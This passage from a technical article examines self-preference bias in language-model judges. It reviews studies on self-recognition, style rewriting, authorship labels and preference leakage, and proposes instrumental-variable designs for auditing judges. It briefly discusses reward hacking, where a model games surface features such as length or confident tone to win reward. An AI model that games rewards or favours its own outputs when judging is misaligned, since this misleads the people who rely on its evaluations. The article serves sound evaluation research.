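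The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy after 500 examples. Across the trained and untrained versions, models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, in a roughly linear relationship. As controls, the researchers trained other copies to say which summary was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read. These copies showed the same relationship, so the researchers concluded that the training procedure had not created it.

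However, all these prompts show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". A model trained on "which did you write?" may carry its answers over to "which is better?" because the prompts look alike. Recognition and preference would then rise together in the trained models, even if recognition does not cause preference in an ordinary judge. Panickssery and colleagues say they could not fully validate the causal claim, and suggest paraphrasing answers to block recognition as a further test.

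Causation may also run the other way, with models guessing authorship from quality. A model that does this will make guesses that correlate with its preferences even if it recognises nothing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own text picked the answer they thought best. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 1,000 texts. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance. For texts of about 500 words, the models guessed a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with those families.

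*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several other studies that do find self-recognition, including one in which a small Llama 3 chat model succeeded on a range of tasks. The test format may explain some of the disagreement. Bai's models saw one text at a time, and the models that Panickssery and colleagues tested did worse in that format than when they saw two texts side by side. A judge that compares pairs may therefore recognize its own writing more easily than one that scores single answers.

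### Crossing content with style

To separate wording from content, an auditor can cross them. Take an answer from the judge's own model, A, and one from a rival, B, and have a rewriter put each answer's content into the other's style. The judge then scores four texts (the numbers are invented):

| | In A's style | In B's style | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's content | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
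| B's content | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |

A's original answer scores 1.8 points higher than B's. Answers in the same row have the same content, so the 0.8-point difference between them is due to A's style. The other 1.0 is due to A's content, since answers in the same column have the same style.

Some or all of the 0.8 may reflect clearer writing in A's style rather than bias. If a judge from an unrelated family scores the same four texts and gives A's style an advantage of 0.3, A's judge gives it 0.5 more. The 0.3 may reflect clarity or a taste that both judges share. The 1.0 for content may likewise reflect better advice, opinions that A's judge shares with A, or both.

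Rewriting errors can also distort the estimates. Only two of the four texts have gone through the rewriter. If rewriting lowers each of their scores by 0.4, the effect of style looks like 1.2 for A's content and 0.4 for B's. The average is still 0.8, but an auditor who tested only one row would be off by 0.4. Sending the originals through the rewriter as well, as in double rewriting, avoids this imbalance. Averaging does not correct the error if the rewriter transfers only half of each style. The rewritten texts would then score 7.6 and 6.6, and the auditor would find an effect of 0.4 for style and 1.4 for content.

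An auditor therefore has to check both that the style changed and that the content didn't. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, checks both. Its rewriting prompts specify linguistic properties and share rules for preserving content. But one of its styles is low confidence, and the example of that style says a systematic study "appears challenging" where another version says it "is difficult". A more hedged claim is arguably a different claim, so style and content do not separate completely.

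An answer is easiest to separate from its style when it is only a few words long. Zhou and colleagues put answers into the judge's style by having GPT-4.1 replace only the few words in the judge's own response that gave the answer. In a page of medical advice, the answer isn't confined to a few words that can be replaced.

Other experiments hold the facts fixed but let each author write freely. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, removed the opening summary from 2,245 human-written résumés, had models write new summaries from the rest of each résumé, and asked the models to choose between summaries. After controlling for linguistic features, they found that GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to human ones by more than 80 percentage points, or roughly 90% against 10%. Results against other models were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries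 to Llama's, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference. Each author chose which achievements to mention, so the preference could come from that choice, from the wording or from better writing that the controls missed.

### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to stop model judges from recognising their own answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, giving an option and a short reason, and then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one had the right option. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its preference for that answer correlated at 0.63 with identifying it as its own.

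Another model then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct answer, and four additional judges showed the same change. For example, Mistral-Small-24B's rate of correct choices in these cases rose from 27% to 34%, and GLM-4.5-Air's rose from 61% to 64%.

Any loss of quality from clumsy synonyms is unlikely to explain most of the change. Judges reacted much less to the swaps when neither answer in the pair was their own, and human annotators found no difference in quality across 2,500 comparisons of original and altered answers.

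An effect of familiarity without recognition is harder to rule out. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits partly because language models are especially sensitive to changes in text they generated. Two unexpected words may make an answer less predictable to the model that wrote it, and so less likely to be preferred, even if the model never identified the answer as its own. Recognition explains some of the results poorly. Mistral-Small-24B identified its own answers in only 8% of cases before the swap and 7% after, yet its judging improved more than that of the other three additional judges.

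A test on programming problems gave similar evidence. The researchers had a model restyle a judge's code and kept only versions that produced the same output on every test, a stronger check on content than most rewriting studies have. Llama-3.3-70B preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct solutions to its own faulty ones 23% of the time before restyling and 55% afterward. It identified about 14% of its own solutions both before and after. These percentages come from only about 22 pairs, so the result is tentative.

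The swaps can also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Counting both the cases where the judge's own answer was right and those where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.

### Why self-preference came back

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge. This increased both self-preference and self-recognition, even though a smaller change in style can help. They suggest that once the styles matched, the judge relied instead on which answer it agreed with.

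The rise in recognition supports this, but it also makes it less clear what the recognition test measures. On a multiple-choice question, a judge can identify its own answer by picking the option it would choose, without recognizing its own style. Its guesses about authorship will then match its preferences.

Real differences in quality may also become easier to see when the styles match. Suppose the judge's own answer is better by 1 point, but the rival's polished style adds 0.8 to its score. Matching the styles raises the judge's lead from 0.2 to 1.0, which looks like stronger self-preference but is a more accurate verdict. On an open question, an auditor could not distinguish this effect from bias without a separate measure of quality. In this experiment, the answer key rules out the simplest form of the effect, in which the judge prefers its own option because it is correct, since that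 option was wrong in every case counted. But the key doesn't cover the explanations, and the wrong option can have the more convincing explanation.

The paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's case. Each judge rewrote only the rival's answer, which defended an option the judge had rejected, and may have dropped some of the evidence in the process. Having an unrelated model paraphrase both answers would reduce this risk.

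Mahbub and Feng also ran a test close to the two-by-two design. They paired the judge's option with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's option with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when their own reasoning supported it, while the weaker judges tended to prefer the rival's reasoning. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognise and favour their own writing. But stronger models also tend to write better explanations, so a judge with no self-preference could produce the same pattern. Scores from an unrelated judge on the same crossed pairs would help to show which explanation is right.

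### Giving both answers a third style

*Beyond the Surface* matched styles by having DeepSeek-V3, rather than the judge, rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" style or a humorous one. It then compared the judges' DBG scores, which measure how far the win rate a judge gives its own answers exceeds the rate an outside panel gives them. The panel excluded DeepSeek-V3 for this test.

| Judge | Style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
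|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four scores fell but stayed above zero, and the paper suggests that content accounts for some of what remains. The two studies selected different cases, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the paraphrasing experiment. Mahbub and Feng looked only at questions where the judge had chosen the wrong option, so agreeing with its own option always counted against it. The instructions in *Beyond the Surface* rarely have a single right answer, and two answers may agree on most points.

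The scores could also fall without any change in bias. Llama-3.1-8B is a small base model, and its answers competed with those of a much larger one. If it judged at random, it would give its own answers a 50% win rate. A panel that gave them 31.3% before rewriting and 42.8% afterwards would then produce exactly the scores in the table, just because DeepSeek-V3 had improved the weaker answers. To rule this out, an auditor should check how much the win rate given by the panel changed.

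### A task with no prose to recognise

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Songeun Chae and four colleagues gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. They asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 sentences most useful for a single story. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Because every sentence came from the pool, the selections contained none of the choosing model's own wording.

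Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge rated its selections highly too. To separate preference from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\,[\text{own selection}] + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selector}} + w_{\text{selection}}$$

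The last three terms account for the judge's severity, the general standing of the model that made the selection, and the particular selection. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is the average amount judges add when rating their own selections. It was +0.181 with all ten judges (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23) and +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 (interval −0.05 to 0.06). These two judges had given at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two neighbouring scores.

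These two judges mattered a lot even though their raw gaps between their own and others' selections were only +0.04 and −0.08. If the coefficient were a simple average over judges, each would have to contribute about 0.9 points. A judge that gives everything nearly the same score can contribute that much if the other judges rate its selections low. Suppose the others rate Llama's selections 1 point below the rest, while Llama rates all selections equally. Llama has shown no preference, but it overrates its own selections by 1 point compared with the other judges.

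The near-zero result depends on excluding judges that barely distinguish between selections, though doing so is reasonable. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, the average was still 0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, which is compatible with either no self-preference or a substantial amount. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 across judges. If it is normally distributed, about one judge in five would favour its own selections by more than half a point, so the average gives little reassurance about any one judge.

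### Whether selections say anything about prose

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have produced self-preference here, because each model's selections followed a characteristic pattern. A simple classifier correctly identified the model behind 50.7% of them, against 10% by chance. But the familiarity explanation that Wataoka and colleagues tested concerns how predictable a text's wording is. The experiment used shared sentences in shuffled order, which removes most of the differences in wording that this explanation depends on, so it provides little evidence about their effect.

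The experiment covers only one of an author's deeper choices, which ingredients to use. It leaves out how an author orders an argument, what they emphasise and which objections they answer. The pattern was also much stronger for some models than for others. The classifier found all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only four of Grok 4.3's and three of Mistral Large 3's, so some judges had little that was distinctive in their own selections to recognise.

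Blind judgments of prose have given a different result. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Wording could explain the difference between the studies, but so could the subject, the models or the use of ranks instead of scores. A more direct test would have the same judges grade the selections and then stories that the models wrote from them.

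### Telling the judge who wrote it

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues kept the selections the same and changed only what they told the judge about them. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of one selection by the judge and one by another model, matched on the scores that the judge had given them without labels. They then presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The average scores were:

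| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved scores by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores with the "own" label and lower scores with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores with the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores with the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores with both.

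The evidence for the label's effect is convincing because it compares the same selection under two labels. The near-zero effect of the true author is much less informative because the matching almost guarantees it. Suppose a judge overrates its own work by 1 point. It gives a 5 to one of its own selections that deserves a 4, and also to another model's selection that deserves a 5. The two form a matched pair, and when the judge scores them again with equal labels, they should still get equal scores because the bias is already in the scores used for matching. Chae and colleagues treat the zero as a check that the matching worked, so only their first experiment is evidence about bias without labels. Matching on outside judges' scores could have revealed such a bias.

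They repeated the label test on 90 research proposals by the same ten models, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten all the proposals in one style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196 on a ten-point scale and also raised novelty and excitement scores, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.116. The label therefore does more than make the judge generous, and may bring in expectations about the kind of proposal a model writes.

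### What a label brings with it

The label "another language model" also tells the judge that an AI made the selection, which a judge without labels might not assume. Haverals and Martin (2025) show in *The human-authorship halo* how much that can matter. They asked 13 models to choose between passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49% of the time. That share fell to 30% with correct labels and rose to 64% with the labels reversed. People's choices shifted in the same direction, but only from 48% to 61%.

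One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose that version in 29% of trials when it was correctly labeled as GPT-4's, and in 64% when it was labeled as a human's. The points lost under the label "another language model" in the selection experiment may therefore partly reflect a penalty for AI authorship. A third label, such as "another person's selection", would help separate that penalty from a preference for one's own work.

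Real model names also carry reputations. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models choose the best of three blog posts, one by each model. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% of the time with correct labels. The name "Claude" tended to raise scores whichever model had written the post, and "Gemini" tended to lower them. The study used only ten blog titles, so the exact figures are uncertain, but swapping model names clearly does not isolate self-preference.

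This may be why names had so little effect in the study by Ansari and colleagues. After correction for multiple tests, revealing them significantly reduced self-preference only in Claude Opus 5. A model may also fail to connect its name with itself. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet.

Label effects also give a rough idea of how much self-recognition could contribute when nobody names the author. Suppose a judge believes an answer is its own with probability $p_1$ when it is and $p_0$ when it isn't, and suppose that belief works like the label in the selection experiment. Recognition would then add about

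$$0.43 \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

points to the judge's own answers. With GPT-4's accuracy on news summaries, the probabilities are 0.735 and 0.265, and the contribution is 0.2 points. If models do no better than guessing, as Bai and colleagues found, it is close to zero. The calculation is generous to recognition, because it assumes that judges consider authorship even when nobody asks them to.

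## Instrumental variables

Rewriting an answer can make it less familiar to a judge, but it often changes the answer's quality too. When economists cannot change a suspected cause on its own, they look for an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) traces this method to Philip Wright's 1928 book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils.

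### A coin toss that changes familiarity

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 pieces of medical advice and wants to know how much a judge rewards predictability, measured as the average log-probability per token. The judge's score rises by 0.8 points for each unit of predictability. But clear advice is both better and easier to predict, so much of that increase may reflect real differences in quality.

The auditor tosses a coin for each text and adds the text to the judge's training data if the coin lands heads. Afterwards, the heads texts are on average 0.5 units more predictable to the judge than the tails texts and score 0.1 points higher. The coin toss did not make any text clearer. If the heads texts score higher only because they have become more predictable, each unit of predictability adds 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 points, and the rest of the 0.8 comes from something else.

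```
                     Clarity ----------+
                        |              |
                        v              v
Coin toss ------> Predictability --> Score
```

The calculation depends on three conditions:

- **Relevance:** the coin toss changes predictability.
- **Independence:** the coin toss is unrelated to anything else that affects the score, such as clarity.
- **Exclusion:** the coin toss affects the score only by changing predictability.

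Let $Z$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, $D$ the predictability of a text, $Y$ its score, and $U$ everything else that affects the score. If $Y = \beta D + U$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z, D) + \mathrm{Cov}(Z, U)$$

The covariance of two variables measures how far they rise and fall together. Independence and exclusion make the last term zero, and relevance means that $\mathrm{Cov}(Z, D)$ is not zero, so we can divide by it:

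$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, D)}$$

When $Z$ is a coin toss, this is the difference in average score between heads and tails divided by the difference in average predictability. Statistical software usually computes the same number with two-stage least squares, which predicts $D$ from $Z$ and then regresses $Y$ on the prediction.

*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) uses instruments to estimate how reputation and position sway voters on Stack Exchange. It notes that relevance is the only condition that can be checked against data. Randomly assigning the instrument guarantees independence, but exclusion always needs an argument about how the instrument works.

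### How a small direct effect changes the answer

In the medical example, exclusion could easily fail. A judge trained on a text that recommends a certain dose may come to believe that the dose is right. It would then score the text higher even if the wording had become no easier to predict. If this direct effect is $\gamma$ and the coin toss raises predictability by $\pi$, the ratio no longer gives $\beta$ but

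$$\beta + \frac{\gamma}{\pi}$$

The table shows what happens when the true effect is 0.2 points per unit:

| Rise in predictability | Score gained through predictability | Score gained directly | Total gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 |

A direct effect of 0.05 points raises the estimate by half. In the last row, training barely changes predictability, and the same direct effect makes the estimate six times too large. An instrument that has little effect on the suspected cause is called a weak instrument.

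Weak instruments also magnify sampling error. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the coin lands heads for half of the 1,000 texts, the difference in average score has a standard error of about 0.06. Dividing by 0.5 gives an already wide 95% interval for the effect, roughly −0.05 to 0.45, and dividing by 0.05 makes the interval ten times as wide.

### Whose effect the ratio measures

If predictability affects the scores of some texts more than others, the ratio gives more weight to the texts whose predictability changed most. Suppose half of the medical texts are stock advice that the judge could already predict well, so training raises their predictability by only 0.2. The other half are unusual, and training raises their predictability by 0.8. Each unit of predictability adds 0.6 points to a stock text's score and 0.1 to an unusual text's score.

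The heads texts then still gain 0.5 units of predictability and 0.1 points on average, so the ratio is still 0.2, but the average effect across the texts is 0.35. The estimate mostly describes unusual texts, while the auditor may care more about the stock phrases that judges see every day.

### Random templates as an instrument for quality

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes an instrument for quality instead of familiarity. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward through features such as length, bullet points or a confident tone without giving people what they want. Fokoué suggests randomly assigning response templates "that constrain format independently of content". The ratio estimator would then give the effect of response quality on human preference, without the influence of surface features.

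Random assignment ensures independence, but exclusion is doubtful because raters can see the format. Suppose a template with short headed sections improves answers by 0.2 units of quality, and each unit of quality is worth 1 rating point. If raters also add 0.3 points because they like the headings, the ratio includes a preference that the instrument was supposed to remove, and equals (0.2 + 0.3) / 0.2 = 2.5 instead of 1.

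A template that changes only the format does not help, because quality may not change at all, and the ratio would then have zero in its denominator. A template that also changes the content, for instance by requiring the main risk to come first, could satisfy relevance, but raters would still see the new layout.

The estimator also needs a measure of quality to calculate $\mathrm{Cov}(Z, D)$. Where no ground truth exists, that is the quantity the auditor lacks.

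None of the four simulations in Fokoué's paper tests an instrument. The simulation on reward hacking removes the influence of length with double machine learning, which adjusts for observed variables. Randomizing templates would still be useful, because the difference in average ratings between two templates measures the total effect of template choice without any assumption about exclusion.

### Features that a reader may not notice

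Instruments are easier to justify when the cause of interest is what a reader perceives in a text. *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2025) discusses an experiment in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of political candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Voters who notice a candidate's military background may differ from those who miss it, so comparing the two groups could mislead us about how perceiving that background changes a voter's rating. Imai and Nakamura use the actual presence of a military background in the text as an instrument for the voter's perception of it.

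Suppose that mentioning military service raises the average rating by 3 points and raises the share of voters who perceive a military background from 5% to 65%. The estimated effect of perceiving one is then 3 / 0.60 = 5 points. This estimate applies to voters who would perceive a military background if the text mentioned service but not otherwise. It assumes that no voter would perceive one only if the text left service out (monotonicity).

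Biographies that mention the army may also differ in length or in the candidate's education, which would violate independence. Imai and Nakamura therefore have an open language model write or reproduce each biography, and use the model's internal representation of the biography to adjust for its other features. This works only if the feature being studied can change while the others stay fixed. It fails in their example "Mrs. Park loves her children", where changing "Mrs." to "Mr." also means changing "her" to "his".

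A later version, *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that exclusion may fail because a feature can influence readers who don't notice it. If 0.6 of the 3 points came from this unnoticed influence, the true effect of perception would be 4 points instead of 5. Asking voters what they perceived can also draw their attention to the feature, so researchers may prefer to ask after the rating.

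An auditor could treat a judge's belief about authorship in the same way. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, changing a selection's label from "another language model" to "your own" raised its score by 0.43 points. If the change also raised the judge's probability of naming itself as the author by 0.8, a complete change of belief would raise the score by about 0.54 points. Part of that increase could still come from the penalty for AI authorship, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

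### A second rater as an instrument for measurement error

Many audits use human ratings to stand in for quality. Random errors in those ratings make the relationship between quality and the judge's score look weaker than it is. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, give the standard formula. If a rating is the true value plus independent noise, the regression slope shrinks by the factor

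$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Suppose true quality and the noise in a human rating both have a variance of 1, and a fair judge's score rises by 0.8 points for each unit of quality. Regressing the judge's score on the human rating then gives a slope of only 0.4, so the regression adjusts for only part of the difference in quality. If the judge's own answers are better than the others, the remaining difference in scores can be mistaken for self-preference.

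A second rater whose errors are independent of the first rater's can correct this. The covariance between the second rating and the judge's score is 0.8, because true quality is all they have in common. The covariance between the two ratings is 1, for the same reason. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives 0.8, the correct slope.

*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) develops an estimator of this kind for research on television advertisements, where two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. Researchers commonly use a small set of human labels to correct a larger set produced by language models. If the human labels are noisy, this correction moves the estimate towards a coefficient that is too small, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove the bias.

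The correction fails when the raters share errors. Suppose half of each rater's noise comes from a liking for confident wording that both raters have and the judge does not. The covariance between the two ratings rises to 1.5, and the estimated slope falls to 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53. If the judge likes confident wording as much as the raters do, the slope returns to 0.8, but it then measures the judge's response to quality and confident wording combined, so the audit counts a shared bias as quality.

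Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a second judge is probably not a valid instrument. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one model judge for training and another for evaluation. Its authors acknowledge that the two judges, Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, probably learned from some of the same web text and so share some assumptions.

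Rescaling the ratings creates another error. Researchers often standardise a rating to have a standard deviation of 1, which already removes some of the effect of noise. In the example with independent errors, the ordinary slope would then be 0.57, and the instrument would overcorrect it to 1.13. Jerzak and Jessee derive a correction for this case, which divides the ordinary slope by the square root of the correlation between the two ratings. The correlation here is 0.5, so the corrected slope is 0.8.

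### Candidate instruments for familiarity

No published study appears to have used an instrument to estimate how familiarity changes a judge's score. The candidates in this table are therefore proposals:

| Candidate | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the judge on randomly chosen texts | Likely if the judge sees each text often enough | Holds | Doubtful, because the judge may also learn the content |
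| Randomly assigned rewrite instructions | Failed in a test on stories | Holds | Fails if rewriting changes quality |
| Random choice of sampling temperature | Strong | Holds | Fails, because a high temperature damages the text |
| Earlier and later checkpoints of the judge | Strong | Doubtful, because many things change at once | Fails, because training changes the judge in other ways |

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested several ways of changing predictability. The researchers wanted pairs of short stories, all written by the open model Zephyr, that were equally good but not equally predictable. They first instructed Zephyr to write a story to which it would give a probability of less than 10%. These stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable to an outside model than ordinary ones. Only 11 of 29 pairs differed in the intended direction, so an instruction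 like this is useless as an instrument.

Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories 0.77 units less predictable, and the higher-temperature story was the less predictable one in 19 of 20 pairs. But when the researchers read four pairs without knowing which story was which, they rated the 1.0 stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the 1.3 stories 2, 3, 4 and 4. One of the 1.3 stories contradicted itself about whether a river still existed.

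In those scores, the high-temperature stories averaged 1.75 points lower on coherence. A judge that scored coherence correctly and ignored predictability would therefore mark them down by 1.75 points. Dividing by 0.77 gives a ratio that wrongly implies the judge rewards predictability by 2.3 points per unit.

Even at a fixed temperature, a model writes a different story each time. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones they read scored only 1 and 2 for coherence. A random seed would be no better as an instrument, because it determines the whole text, including its quality.

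### Comparing checkpoints of one judge

Another option is to keep the texts fixed and change the judge. Some open-model developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Each checkpoint judges the same texts, so the quality of the texts cannot differ between checkpoints.

Training changes which text is familiar to a model. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed the open models Zephyr and OLMo-2 from their base versions through later training. Stories written after preference training were 0.57 units more predictable to OLMo-2's final version than to its base version, while stories written by the base version were 0.43 units less predictable to the final version.

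However, training also changed how the models judged. When asked which story was more creative, OLMo-2 came to favour longer stories and one of the two answer positions more strongly. Its base version preferred a story to a scrambled copy of the same words 95% of the time, but its final version did so only 48% of the time. When asked which was "better" instead, the final version chose the intact story 98% of the time. A change in scores between checkpoints could come from any of these shifts, so the exclusion restriction fails.

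The researchers estimated each judge's preference for predictable stories by regression, holding length fixed, rather than using the checkpoints as an instrument. They found that this preference grew little with training. When judges were asked which story was better, the estimated growth was below 1 percentage point for every trained judge, with an upper bound of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The judges read only stories by the other model family, so this result provides little evidence about self-preference.

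### Random training exposure

Random exposure is the most promising candidate, because researchers who study memorisation already do most of what it requires. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines a model's memorisation of a text as the difference in its expected performance on that text when trained with and without it. In the medical example, the same comparison gives the denominator of the ratio.

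Existing training sets sometimes contain a suitable random assignment. The Pile, a large public collection of text, was randomly split into training and test documents, and *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) treats this split as a randomised trial. Some Wikipedia pages were in the training set, where each counted three times, and others were in the test set, which the model never trained on. Comparing how well the model memorised the two groups can therefore give an estimate of the effect of training on a page.

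Without random assignment, the effect of exposure is much harder to establish. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments of an item's popularity follow its frequency in the training data more closely than its popularity on Wikipedia. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that all ten reward models it tested gave higher scores to more common words when the prompt asked for the best thing. Common words are often more positive, and adjusting for this weakened the pattern for "best", but the pattern remained significant in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing. In both studies, common items may differ from rare ones in unmeasured ways.

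In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a resource close to what an audit would need. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and inserted selected texts into the training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. For some sentences, they had two paraphrases and inserted one at random.

An auditor could use those paraphrases as follows:

1. Ask the trained model which of the two paraphrases is better, in both orders.
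2. Record how much more often it picks the one it saw in training than it would by chance.
3. Measure how much more predictable training made that paraphrase, compared with the other.
4. Divide the first difference by the second.

This design makes the exclusion restriction more plausible. A fact the model learned from one paraphrase supports both equally well, so learning it gives neither an advantage. The choice between the paraphrases was random, so differences in their quality should average out over many pairs.

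Hubble's models may judge poorly because they are small and were not built for that purpose. The instrument may also be weak for texts that appeared only a few times in training, because the models memorised a text less well when the rest of the training data was larger. Remembering an exact sentence may also affect a judge differently from recognising a house style, which is what worries most auditors.

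Exposure can also happen within a single conversation. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models five social media feeds in a row, with one statement repeated in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones. In 336,000 ratings, each model behaved differently:

- Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements as more true, beyond any general rise in its ratings.
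- Qwen2.5-7B gave them higher ratings in general, including for interest and importance.
- Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly more true but lowered its other ratings.
- GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change.

This direct experiment, which uses no instrument, shows that the effect of exposure can depend on both the judge and the question. Gemma's result also raises doubt about the exclusion restriction, because exposure may change which claims a model treats as true as well as how familiar the wording is to it.

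### Preference leakage

Researchers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model or a related one then judges the student, it may favour the style that the student learned from the larger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training copies of the same student on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3 gave to the same 30,000 prompts. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

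The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates that it and a second judge give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two judges.

For Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences that cancel in the comparison. The effect grew with the share of model-written answers in the training data. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the two teachers, and to 2.8% when they were models from an older series.

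The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, although a trained classifier identified the student correctly 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Both results are consistent with familiar style affecting judges even when they can't identify the student, though the rewriting may also have changed the answers' quality.

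The choice of teacher resembles an instrument, because the researchers controlled it and it changed how the students wrote. Comparing two judges on the same answers removes differences in the students' general quality. But Li and colleagues measured only the effect on win rates, which corresponds to the numerator of the ratio, and not how much more predictable each student's answers had become to its teacher. Students may also learn their teacher's opinions and mistakes, and a judge could favour these regardless of wording. The experiment also differs from random exposure, which changes what the judge learned rather than what the student learned.

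DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, found no such effect in a system that coaches dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude and had five judges score the resulting models. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. This is only weak evidence against preference leakage. The training sets were much smaller than those of Li and colleagues, and every model had learned from at least 1,000 examples, so a preference that formed before that point would not appear as a trend across the three sizes.

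### When an auditor needs no instrument

An auditor who can assign familiarity directly can compare the average scores of the two groups. In the medical example, the coin toss shows that adding a text to the judge's training raises the text's average score by 0.1 points. This estimate requires random assignment but not the exclusion restriction, because it includes every way training could affect the score. A company can use it to tell whether its judge favours texts from the judge's own training data.

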